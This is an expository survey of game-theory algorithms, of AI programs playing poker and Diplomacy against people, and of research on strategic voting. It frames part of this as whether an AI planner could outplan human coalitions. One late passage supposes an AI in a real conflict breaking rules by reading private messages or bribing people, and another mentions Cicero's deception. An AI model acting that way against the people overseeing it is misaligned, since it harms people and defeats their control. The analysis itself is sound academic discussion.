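The players' actual payoffs add up to zero, so the sum of the *wᵢ* can't be negative. It equals zero only when everyone is playing a best response, which makes the solution a Nash equilibrium. For 30 players with two actions each, the program has just 60 payoff conditions.

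The equilibrium still doesn't give a lone planner the guarantee it would have against one opponent, because an opponent might accept losses in its other contests to hurt the planner. When payoffs don't add up to zero, an equilibrium can still be approximated. Deng and colleagues cite a polynomial-time method that gets arbitrarily close to a 1/2-approximate equilibrium in any polymatrix game, however many players it has.

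When a game has many interchangeable players, another shortcut is to approximate it with a *mean-field game*, which replaces the crowd with the share of players in each situation and models what one more player would do. If the game is well behaved, the error shrinks roughly like 1/√*N* for *N* players, which is about 1% for 10,000. But Yardim, Goldman and He showed in 2024 that the approximation can be poor in longer games unless the crowd is enormous, and that computing an equilibrium of the mean-field game is PPAD-complete in general. The problem is easier when crowding makes an option less attractive, as on a busy road. Mean-field models also assume that no single player's choice affects the whole crowd, which is not true of a coalition with a commander.

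Hidden information can be less of an obstacle if players keep receiving useful clues. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi proved in 2022 that a single agent in a POMDP can find a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time if its observations are informative enough. Their condition is that if two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the probabilities they give for the next observation must differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount. For example, suppose each hint about the tiger is right 85% of the time. If one agent starts out 50% sure that the tiger is on the left and another starts out 90% sure, both will be more than 99% sure after three hints pointing left. Older observations hardly change an agent's belief, so it can plan using only recent ones.

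Good clues alone aren't enough for teammates. Liu and Zhang extended the result to several agents in 2023, but their agents share some of their information as they go.

### Learning from regret

Many game-playing programs rely on *regret matching*, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. After each round, the player calculates how much more each action would have earned than the chosen action and adds the difference to that action's running total, called its *regret*. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret.

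Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors gains 1 point for a win and loses 1 point for a defeat. The player starts with rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the action would have earned | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Regret after one round | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability in the next round | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

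For a player with *A* actions, the average regret after *T* rounds is at most the range of payoffs times √(*A*/*T*). In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have an average regret of at most ε, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching to another strategy.

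With more players, or with partly shared interests, the players' average strategies can be useless. Suppose the two trucks at the one-lane bridge take turns, so that each crosses alone half the time and neither driver has any regret. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time. But if they followed those averages by tossing separate coins, they would crash in a quarter of their meetings, and each would lose 2 on average. Only the joint record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

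In the long run, a lone planner using regret matching does at least about as well as if it had always played any single action against the moves its opponents actually made. This holds for any number of opponents, and the planner never has to predict their moves or compute their equilibrium. But the guarantee treats those moves as fixed, so regret matching may miss a strategy that would have done better by changing how the opponents responded.

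### Applying regret to a game tree

Poker has far too many complete strategies for a player to keep a regret for each one. *Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione published in 2007, keeps a separate set of regrets for each situation the player might face. It multiplies each regret by the probability that chance and the other players would lead to that situation if the player tried to reach it. Zinkevich and his co-authors proved that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in these situations.

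A small card game shows how the calculation works. Two players each put one chip in the pot. The first gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and the second doesn't see it. The first player can give up, losing one chip, or bet another. After a bet, the second player can fold, losing one chip, or call. If the second player calls, the first wins two chips with a high card and loses two with a low one.

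CFR starts with both players choosing at random. With a low card, a bet wins 1 half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average of −0.5. Giving up earns −1, and the current strategy averages −0.75, so the regret is 0.25 for betting and −0.25 for giving up. CFR halves these to 0.125 and −0.125 because the first player gets a low card half the time. Betting with a high card and calling also have positive regret, so in the second round the first player always bets and the second always calls.

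Bluffing with a low card now loses two chips, while giving up would lose one. CFR adds half the difference, 0.5, to the regret for giving up, bringing it to 0.375, compared with 0.125 for bluffing. The first player therefore bluffs one time in four in the third round. In equilibrium, it would bluff one time in three, and its average bluffing rate approaches that rate as the rounds continue.

CFR updates every situation in one pass through the tree, so it needs much less memory than solving the whole game as a linear program. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) reports that linear programming could handle games with about 10⁸ states, while newer methods such as CFR could handle about 10¹². A variant of CFR later solved two-player limit hold'em almost exactly.

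The guarantee for CFR's average strategy requires two players, opposite interests and perfect recall. With three or more players, CFR runs the same way and its regrets still shrink, but the resulting strategies needn't form a Nash equilibrium or protect a player who uses them.

### Solving a smaller game

A game that is too large even for CFR may still have a useful *abstraction*, a smaller game that merges similar situations or leaves out some actions. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that abstraction was long the leading approach to large games with hidden information. In the usual method, as *Abstraction Agent* (2026) describes it, a program sorts the players' private hands into a small number of buckets and solves the game in which players know only their bucket. It then plays the resulting strategy in the original game, treating all hands in a bucket alike. If players can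 choose how much to bet, the program must also translate bets that the smaller game leaves out, for example by treating a bet of five chips as a bet of four.

Some abstractions simplify a game without losing anything that matters to strategy. Gilpin and Sandholm found a way to merge only strategically equivalent situations, which let them solve a poker game with 3.1 billion nodes. Larger games usually require merging situations that aren't equivalent.

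Kroer and Sandholm have proved limits on the resulting error, including in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014). In a game where each player moves once, if every payoff in the smaller game is off by at most δ, then players who follow an equilibrium of the smaller game can each gain at most 2δ in the original game by changing only their own strategy. In longer games, the limit also depends on how much merging situations changes the odds of reaching them. A planner could use such a limit to choose which situations to merge.

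But a limit on the error doesn't guarantee that a more detailed abstraction gives a better strategy. Waugh and colleagues tested this on Leduc hold'em, a poker game played with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets a private card, and a shared card appears after the first round of betting. The game is small enough to calculate a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how much worse it does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. In every abstraction shown, the player knows only whether the shared card matches its private card.

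| Private cards that the player can tell apart | Opponent has the same abstraction | Opponent has no abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 755.8 | 219.3 |
| Kings from the rest | 272.2 | 69.0 |
| Jacks from the rest | 440.6 | 126.3 |
| All three | 359.9 | 55.2 |

When both players used the same abstraction, distinguishing jacks from queens raised exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Even the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer game was exploitable by 357.7, so the solver's choice of equilibrium doesn't fully explain the increase. Adding actions could also raise exploitability. In a version with flexible bets, a player whose only bet size was all-in was exploitable by 238.0. Letting both sides also bet the size of the pot raised this to 373.3, although an abstraction with four bet sizes lowered it to 94.0.

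Waugh and colleagues explain the effect with a zero-sum game in which the row player earns the amounts shown.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Row B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player does best by choosing B with probability 8/9, which guarantees about 5.33. Suppose an abstraction leaves out columns *c* and *d*. Any probability of B from 5/8 to 1 then seems to guarantee 7, but in the full game it guarantees at least 3.75. Adding *c* to the abstraction lowers the probability of B to 6/11. This seems to guarantee about 6.36, but column *d* reduces it to about 3.27 because the row player has adjusted to *c* and not to *d*.

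The right-hand column of the Leduc table shows a safe alternative, which is to use no abstraction for the opponent. A finer abstraction for the player can then never make the player's solution more exploitable, because the solver finds the strategy with the best guarantee against every possible opponent, and a finer abstraction only adds strategies to its options. *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall* (2025) proves the same for a class of abstractions that merge private signals such as cards.

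The drawback is a larger game to solve, since the solver must keep every detail of the opponent's side. In Leduc hold'em, a player that couldn't tell any private cards apart but prepared for an unrestricted opponent was less exploitable than one that could tell all three apart but prepared for an opponent with the same abstraction as its own.

Abstraction is still useful despite these failures. Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that, roughly speaking, the team with the largest abstraction won the annual computer poker competition each year. Kroer and Sandholm's error bounds are also consistent with the failures, because finer detail can lower the maximum possible error while the actual error rises but stays below that maximum. A planner can't safely assume that using more computing power to add detail will always improve its strategy. This slightly supports the idea that hardness limits the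 gains from extra computing power.

Some abstractions save space by letting a player forget what it knew earlier. *A Practical Use of Imperfect Recall* (Waugh, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2009) reports that some algorithms then lose their guarantees and others stop being well defined. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) gives conditions under which CFR keeps its regret guarantee. With three or more players, an abstraction may still preserve an approximate equilibrium, but the planner first has to find an equilibrium of the smaller game. Even an exact equilibrium wouldn't guarantee the planner its payoff against the other players.

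### Looking a few moves ahead

A chess program looks several moves ahead and estimates the value of each position it reaches, often with a neural network, instead of calculating to the end of the game. Hidden information makes this harder because the value of a position depends on how the players got there. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors stops searching after its own move, before its opponent replies. Each move is worth 0 in equilibrium, so the program would rate always playing rock as highly as choosing at random.

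DeepStack, a poker program published in 2017, avoids this by giving its network the probability of every hand each player might hold. In two-player hold'em, that means 2,652 probabilities, because each player has 1,326 possible hands. During play, the program runs CFR on the next part of the game and uses the network's estimates where the search stops. It also tracks how much the opponent could already expect to earn, so that its new strategy doesn't let the opponent earn more.

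Brown, Sandholm and Amos proposed another solution in 2018. At the point where the search stops, the opponent chooses among several ways of playing the rest of the game, so a predictable strategy gets a low value.

With two players and opposite interests, DeepStack's exploitability has an upper limit that falls as the network's estimates improve and the number of CFR rounds grows. The basis for this guarantee no longer holds with more players, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs. In the bridge game, a truck earns 1 in the equilibrium where it always goes and 0 in the one where it always waits, so there is no single correct value for a network to learn. Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, lets each player choose among four ways of continuing but has no such guarantee.

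A program can also learn a simplified model of a game, called an abstraction, from play and search it during the game. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) describes one such method. In a small version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, the learned abstraction reflected the game's real structure once it was allowed to be large enough. A poor abstraction did less harm when an accurate value network took over before the abstraction's later mistakes could matter. Each training run on the small games took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

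### Learning by self-play

Programs can also learn without building a game tree. A neural network assigns probabilities to the available moves, plays many games against copies of itself, and raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. In games with hidden information, the simplest version can cycle through the same strategies. If the copies often play rock, the network learns to play paper, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again.

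One remedy is to penalise the network for moving too far from a reference strategy. Once the network's strategy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues described in 2022, learned this way. In two-player zero-sum games, idealised versions of the method approach an equilibrium, but a neural network only approximates them.

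Simple methods have also done better than many researchers expected. In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly in five large games and found that specialised methods, including those based on CFR, did no better than standard learning methods across thousands of training runs. Later that year, Sokota and colleagues reported a program that played Stratego far better than top humans. It combined self-play with search and cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The enormous size of Stratego's game tree was therefore a poor guide to the computing power needed to beat people.

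A strategy can be strong and still be exploitable. Wang and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had learned largely through self-play. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mainly by setting up positions in which KataGo misjudged large circular groups of stones. It was much weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go, and human players learned to use the same trick.

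With several players, self-play can also teach habits that work only among the copies trained together. The lemonade sellers had a similar problem when the equilibria they computed separately were incompatible. Two trucks trained together might learn that the northbound one always goes first. If that northbound truck met a southbound one trained on the opposite rule, both would drive onto the bridge.

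## How have programs fared against several human opponents at once?

In 2019, the poker program Pluribus beat five professionals at six-player poker, although no theorem guaranteed that its methods would work with more than two players. Other programs have since outscored most of their human opponents at Diplomacy, a seven-player game of shifting alliances. In both games, though, each person played for themselves, so the results show how well a program can do among several rivals but are much weaker evidence of how it would do against people working together to stop it.

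### Poker against five professionals

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus on 13 professionals who had each won at least $1 million. Five at a time played against one copy of the program, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each player started every hand with $10,000 in chips, and two players had to put $50 and $100 into the pot before play began.

Pluribus won an average of about $4.80 per hand in games with a $100 forced bet. The standard error, which measures how far luck is likely to have shifted the average, was $2.50. A player who folded every hand would lose about $25 per hand. The $4.80 average includes a correction for lucky cards that reduces the variance about ninefold. Without that correction, the same precision would have taken about 90,000 hands.

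A break-even program would do this well by luck about 2.8% of the time. This is a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was better than the professionals. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that it was worse, would give about 5.6%, just above the usual limit of 5%. The players also played 13 more hands than planned, and including just those 13 would have raised the program's average by about 7%.

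In a second experiment, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Luck alone would produce a result at least this good about 1.4% of the time. The program won in both experiments, so luck is unlikely to explain the two results together, but the size of its advantage remains uncertain.

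Training Pluribus took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Brown and Sandholm explain that the part of the game the program has to search grows exponentially with the number of players. Pluribus looked only a limited distance ahead, which they estimate reduced the computing power and memory it needed by a factor of at least 100,000. This approximation was enough to beat professionals, who couldn't search the whole game either.

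The professionals knew which player was Pluribus and had 12 days to study its play, while the program never adapted to theirs. Its results stayed fairly steady, so the professionals probably didn't find a serious weakness.

The rules of poker forbid collusion, and the experimenters told the players not to collude. Five players who shared their cards would know ten private cards, while Pluribus would know only its own two. They could also give up their own hands to help whichever player had the best chance of beating it. Pluribus had learned by playing against copies of itself that each played to win individually, so the experiment doesn't show how it would do against such a team.

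Facebook AI (2019) called Pluribus the first program to beat top human players in a complex game with more than two players or two teams. That description excludes Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Brown and Sandholm treat it as a two-player game because teammates share a goal and can communicate without limits. They note that programs had beaten top humans at Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but that people learned to beat the programs with experience. A program's early wins against people who can talk to each other may therefore not last.

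### Self-play in Diplomacy

A player can hardly win Diplomacy without help, whereas poker offers few chances to cooperate. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, each starting with three or four centres and as many military units. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Players write secret orders each turn and can have a unit support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to a rival. Experienced players often draw because the others tend to combine against anyone who gets close to 18 centres.

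If nobody wins, a common scoring system squares each player's number of centres and divides the result by the sum of all the players' squares. If four players finish with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the squares are 144, 100, 64 and 16, so the leader scores 144/324, or 44%. Seven equally good players would average 1/7 each, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play, without records of human games. "No-press" means the players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through moves. DORA learned to pick a few promising sets of orders from the enormous number possible each turn, and to find an approximate equilibrium among them.

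In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It averaged 87%, with a standard error of 6 points, or 78% after a correction for luck. It won all 13 of its games as Austria, the easier side. However, a program that Bakhtin and colleagues trained solely to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it.

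The same method did much worse with seven players. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one copy of a program against six copies of another. One of the other programs, SearchBot from *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), had learned from human games. They also trained their own program, which started from human games and then improved by self-play.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Average score of the single copy |
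|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7% |
| Program that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4% |
| Program that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7% |
| DORA | Program that started from human games | 2.2% ± 0.4% |

The two runs of DORA used the same method with different random numbers. Each scored well below an equal share, 14.3%, when it played alone against six copies of the other. If one had simply been the better player, it should have scored at least an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs had probably settled into different equilibria, as the lemonade sellers did when each computed its own equilibrium. For example, if France supports an attack from one province while its ally attacks from another,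 the support is wasted, even though either plan would have worked if both had chosen it.

The table also shows how well a group can do without planning against anyone. The six copies of DORA competed with one another, but they shared the same habits, and an outsider that didn't know those habits could hardly score. People who share customs that a program hasn't learned might get some of the same protection until it learns them.

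### Learning how people play

Programs improved a great deal once they had a model of human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate people and then let a program called Diplodocus improve by self-play. During self-play, each simulated player tried to maximise

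expected payoff − λ × (distance from the imitated human strategy).

A large λ keeps a player close to human habits, and a small λ lets it depart from them when that is to its advantage. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values but uses a very small one for itself, so it predicts fairly human behaviour from them and searches for a strong reply. Each turn, it considers at most 30 likely sets of orders per player.

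Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had one program and six humans, who each played for themselves. Four programs played 50 games each: DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the imitated human strategy.

| Player | Games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, first version | 50 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus, second version | 50 | 26% ± 4% |
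| Second-ranked player, a human | 13 | 25% ± 6% |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4% |
| Human with the most games | 57 | 22% ± 3% |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3% |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored about three standard errors above an equal share, so they were clearly better than the average participant. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't conclusively show that the programs were better than the best humans. The lead over the human with the most games, for instance, is only about one standard error. The company running the tournament also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games early.

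DORA, which used the method that had beaten top humans one against one, got only about an equal share when it played among six of them. BRBot did better than DORA, but in games among many different programs it scored only 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues think a best response to an imitation of people relies too much on mistakes that the imitation makes more often than real people do. A planner that predicts a coalition's behaviour could have the same problem.

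To prevent alliances outside the game, the organisers kept everyone anonymous and paid players by the hour, so that nobody could earn more by colluding. Players knew that each game included a program but not which player it was. Three expert players later judged the programs' moves without knowing which program had made them. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three also chose a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

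### Negotiating with people

Ordinary Diplomacy lets players talk privately between turns and make agreements, which aren't binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, the first program to reach a human level in this version. Cicero combined a planner like that of Diplodocus with a language model trained on 12.9 million messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner chose moves for Cicero and for the person it was talking to, and the language model wrote messages to fit those moves. Filters then removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much.

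Cicero couldn't read its opponents' messages to each other, so it had to allow for deals it didn't know about. It predicted each opponent's moves separately and drew 1,000 combinations from these predictions. It then gave more weight to combinations that coordinating players would be likely to choose, and looked for a good reply to the weighted sample. With six opponents, 1,000 combinations are a tiny fraction of those possible, but they were enough for strong play.

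Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, and it came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues don't give a standard error. The seven players' scores in each game sum to 100%, so an average of 25.8% for Cicero means the other six must average 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues' observation that Cicero scored more than double the average of its 82 opponents therefore adds little.

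A score of 25.8% also means that the six opponents together kept about three-quarters of the points. Cicero was better than most individual players, but it didn't beat the other six combined. Hardly any planner could beat six opponents who were united from the start, because they would have at least 18 units against its four at most.

Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing with an AI, although the website had told users that it took part in AI research. One player mentioned a suspicion in a chat after a game, but the others did not pursue it. The opponents could therefore team up against Cicero because it was leading, but not because it was a program. It is unclear how much this helped Cicero. Players who knew it was an AI might have refused to make deals with it, or they might have found it a useful ally because it was mostly honest with the players it talked to.

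Cicero used conversation to agree on the current turn and didn't account for how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared Cicero's use of persuasion and deception with that of human players to find out whether it had mastered communication as well as tactics. The paper's title suggests that Cicero was better at tactics.

### Language models since 2025

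Cicero needed a large collection of Diplomacy games and a specially built planner. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any general-purpose language model play the full game, including negotiation, without this preparation. Earlier attempts had needed either the most advanced models or special training, because a position in Diplomacy takes so much information to describe. Larger models did best in their experiments, but smaller ones still played adequately. Duffy and colleagues also note that results vary a lot from match to match, so ranking the models takes many games.

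*SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have long since overtaken. In its first, basic test, the other powers never moved or built, and nobody negotiated. In later games, two to five agents controlled the powers.

Training a language model specifically for Diplomacy still helps. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a model trained to play the game without talking. It controlled one power while copies of another program controlled the other six. Against earlier programs, including Cicero, its average score was 23.0%, well above an equal share of one-seventh (14.3%), but it lost 27.4% of the games. None of the programs used their equilibrium search in this comparison, so Cicero wasn't playing at full strength.

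These tests mainly compare programs with one another. They don't show whether a general-purpose language model could match Cicero's results against six people, and they predate the strongest models of 2026.

### One player against a crowd

In a few chess games, thousands of people have played as a team against one champion. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played White against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each of their moves. He won in 62 moves over four months, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

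Magnus Carlsen did less well against a larger crowd, which forced a draw in May 2025 by repeating the same position three times (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*). LatestLY (2025) reports that Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win by a wide margin. He had White, and each side had 24 hours for every move. The game used a randomised starting position, so neither side could rely on the well-known openings of ordinary chess.

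Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, mentions three other games of this kind.

| Year | Lone player | Crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | more than 50,000 people | Kasparov won |
| 2002 | Magnus Carlsen, aged 11 | users of a Norwegian website | draw |
| 2014 | Magnus Carlsen | people in Norway | Carlsen won |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | about 70,000 people | Anand won |
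| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | about 143,000 people | draw |

The crowd didn't win any of these games. Five games with different champions and rules are too few to show whether larger crowds do better. A group of mentors advised the 2025 crowd, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025). Voters had a day for each move, so some may also have consulted chess programs.

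In the theory, a crowd that votes on every chess move counts as a single player, and both sides see the whole board. A larger crowd may find better moves, but it doesn't enlarge the champion's planning problem. These games therefore don't support the idea that a coalition becomes harder to outplan simply because it grows.

These games show that thousands of strangers can coordinate well enough to draw with one of the best players in the world, at least when they have time and good advice. Carlsen praised the crowd's play as sound but thought it might not have chosen the most enterprising moves. Cautious play was enough because a draw was available. People trying to stop a powerful opponent may be in a similar position if they only need to avoid losing. But the lone player in these games was human, so the same crowd might not have drawn with a leading chess program.

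### Coalitions that no program has faced

None of these contests set a program against a large coalition of people who knew they were playing a program and could talk freely. The poker professionals knew, but they weren't allowed to work together. Cicero's opponents could make alliances, but they numbered only six and didn't know that one player was a program. The chess crowds were large and united, but they played against a person. The human teams in Dota 2 probably come closest, with five players on a side.

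The people in these games also couldn't change the rules. In a real conflict, people might cut off the program's access to computers, bring in outsiders or refuse to deal with it at all. An AI could break rules as well, for example by reading its opponents' private messages or paying some of them to change sides. Games with fixed rules give no evidence about which side would gain more without them.

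A program would also have less chance to practise for a real conflict. Pluribus and DORA trained by playing enormous numbers of games with exact rules, and the programs that did well against people in Diplomacy learned from records of human play. In an unfamiliar conflict, a program would have to guess at some of the rules and might have few records of how people behave. People would have little experience too, but they would have far more to lose than the players in these games. The poker professionals played for a guaranteed fee and a share of $50,000. People defending their livelihoods or lives might try much harder to cooperate, or fear might divide them.

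## Has computational hardness protected elections from strategic voting?

Since 1989, voting theorists have tried to protect elections by looking for voting rules under which working out how to vote strategically is NP-hard. Later work found that under these rules a successful strategic vote is usually easy to find when one exists, so hardness has probably protected few real elections. Some of the rules do resist strategic voting, but apparently for other reasons.

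### How one voter can gain

In research on voting, *manipulation* means submitting a ranking other than one's true preferences to get a better result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule can always prevent it. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, states the theorem for rules that accept any ranking of three or more candidates and always choose a single winner. Under every such rule, either one fixed voter always gets their favourite, some candidate can never win, or some voter can sometimes gain by manipulation.

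The single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its president, shows how. If no candidate has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining name on it. This repeats until someone has a majority. Suppose nine people vote as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clark | Bell | Adams |
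| 2 | Adams | Bell | Clark |
| 2 | Bell | Clark | Adams |
| 1 (Dana) | Adams | Bell | Clark |

Bell has only two first-place votes and drops out. Both votes pass to Clark, who beats Adams 6–3. Clark is Dana's last choice. If Dana puts Bell first instead of Adams, Adams drops out, the two remaining Adams votes pass to Bell, and Bell beats Clark 5–4.

### Making the right ballot hard to find

Dana could find this ballot by trying all six possible rankings. But ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed that a voting rule might be safe from strategic voting in practice if no fast method could find such a ballot.

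They first showed that many common rules lack this protection. One is the Borda rule, which gives a candidate more points the higher a voter ranks them. A manipulator can put their favourite first, then fill each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. With twenty candidates, the manipulator has to check at most 190 placements.

The method fails for a rule that chess tournaments have used to break ties. Candidates score a point for each rival they beat head to head, and ties are decided by the scores of the rivals they beat, so helping one candidate also helps everyone who beat that candidate. In the hardness proof, the other voters leave many pairs of candidates level, and the manipulator's ballot decides each pair. The manipulator's favourite wins only if, for each of several rivals, at least one of three particular candidates loses. Choosing the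 ballot therefore amounts to solving 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

Bartholdi and Orlin (1991), in *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting*, proved that STV is also NP-hard to manipulate, even for one voter who knows every other ballot. The search grows because saving a candidate from elimination in one round changes which candidates receive transferred ballots in later rounds. If one vote would save Bell, for example, a program has to follow the count both with Bell still in the race and with Bell eliminated.

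Saving Bell ties up the manipulator's vote until Bell eventually drops out, so at least two candidates leave before the next free choice. If *T*(*m*) is the number of possibilities to follow with *m* candidates, then

*T*(*m*) ≤ *T*(*m* − 1) + *T*(*m* − 2).

In the worst case, the running time of an algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang grows like 1.62^*m*, where *m* is the number of candidates. The Fibonacci numbers grow at the same rate. For twenty candidates, 1.62^*m* is only about 15,500, so a computer could complete the search for an ordinary public election even in the worst case.

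### Typical elections are easy to search

The manipulation problem could also be solved in practice for elections with many more candidates. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, improved the algorithm and tested it on random votes. With 128 voters and 128 candidates, the worst-case bound is more than 10²⁶ steps, but the program needed about 159,000 on average and took three minutes on an ordinary computer.

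Walsh estimated that the search work grew like 1.008^*m* for *m* candidates when the number of voters stayed fixed. This looks too optimistic for his largest elections, because doubling both voters and candidates from 64 to 128 multiplied the steps by 165. That is about 8% more work per added candidate, still far below the worst case of 62%. The slow searches came in elections with many voters and many candidates, where one voter could rarely change the result anyway.

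He found similar results with ten science teams' rankings of 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft and with votes from a university hiring committee. These tests were only partly realistic because he created larger elections by reusing ballots and duplicating candidates.

Perhaps a cleverer rule could make most elections hard to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, explain why this is unlikely, using a method that works with almost any rule:

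1. Submit any ballot and see who wins.
2. For each other candidate in turn, submit a ballot with that candidate first and the current winner last.
3. Stop as soon as somebody else wins.

In the nine-voter election, Dana's honest ballot makes Clark win, but ranking Bell first and Clark last makes Bell win, so the method succeeds almost immediately. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the method finds every possible winner if the manipulators can make exactly two candidates win and if ranking a candidate first and a rival last doesn't make the rival win.

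They argue that most manipulable elections meet both conditions. As the number of voters grows, the candidates' totals tend to spread out. The top two may still be close enough for a few votes to matter, but a near-tie among three is much rarer. In simulations with three candidates, the share of manipulable elections that met the conditions approached 100% for all the common rules when voters tended to agree on who was best. It stayed above 70% in large elections even when votes were completely random. With five candidates, they could not confirm such a high share for STV, partly because their test for it was very cautious.

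*Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) reviews this and later work and calls the hardness barrier "ineffective against manipulation in many settings".

### How often a random lie works

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) examines whether a voter could gain by voting strategically without any search. It assumes that every ranking is equally likely and considers three-candidate rules that are not close to a dictatorship or to excluding a candidate. Under these rules, if a random voter switches to a random ballot, the chance that this voter gains is at least a constant divided by the number of voters.

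With three candidates, a voter has only six ballots to try, so this result has no direct bearing on computational hardness, as Friedgut and colleagues point out. In *The Geometry of Manipulation*, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009) extended the approach to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike. They concluded that hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". Mossel and Rácz (2011) removed the equal-treatment requirement in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*.

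The guarantees are extremely weak at realistic sizes. Isaksson and colleagues prove that a random election with *n* voters and *q* candidates offers somebody a profitable lie with probability at least

10⁻⁴ · ε² · *n*⁻³ · *q*⁻³⁰,

where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship and is at most 1. For 100 voters and four candidates, this is less than 1 in 10²⁸. The theorem matters because the bound shrinks only polynomially, so opportunities can't become exponentially rare as elections grow. Mossel and Rácz say that their own bounds aren't tight, and the true chances may be much higher. Walsh's experiments are better evidence about elections of ordinary size.

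Friedgut and colleagues also give two reasons not to dismiss the hardness defence altogether. Real votes are not uniformly random, and perhaps only a few voters can quickly find a way to benefit from misreporting their preferences.

### Groups need numbers more than clever plans

One vote rarely decides a large election, so manipulators usually need to work in a group. Conitzer and Walsh report that under the Borda rule, finding the best false ballots for two manipulators is NP-hard, although finding the best one for a single manipulator is easy.

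But a group can often make up for an imperfect plan with a little extra support. Zuckerman and colleagues analysed a simple method for Borda, in which members write their ballots one after another. Each member puts the group's candidate first and ranks the others in reverse order of their current scores, so the strongest rival comes last. This method never needs more than one member beyond the number a perfect plan would require.

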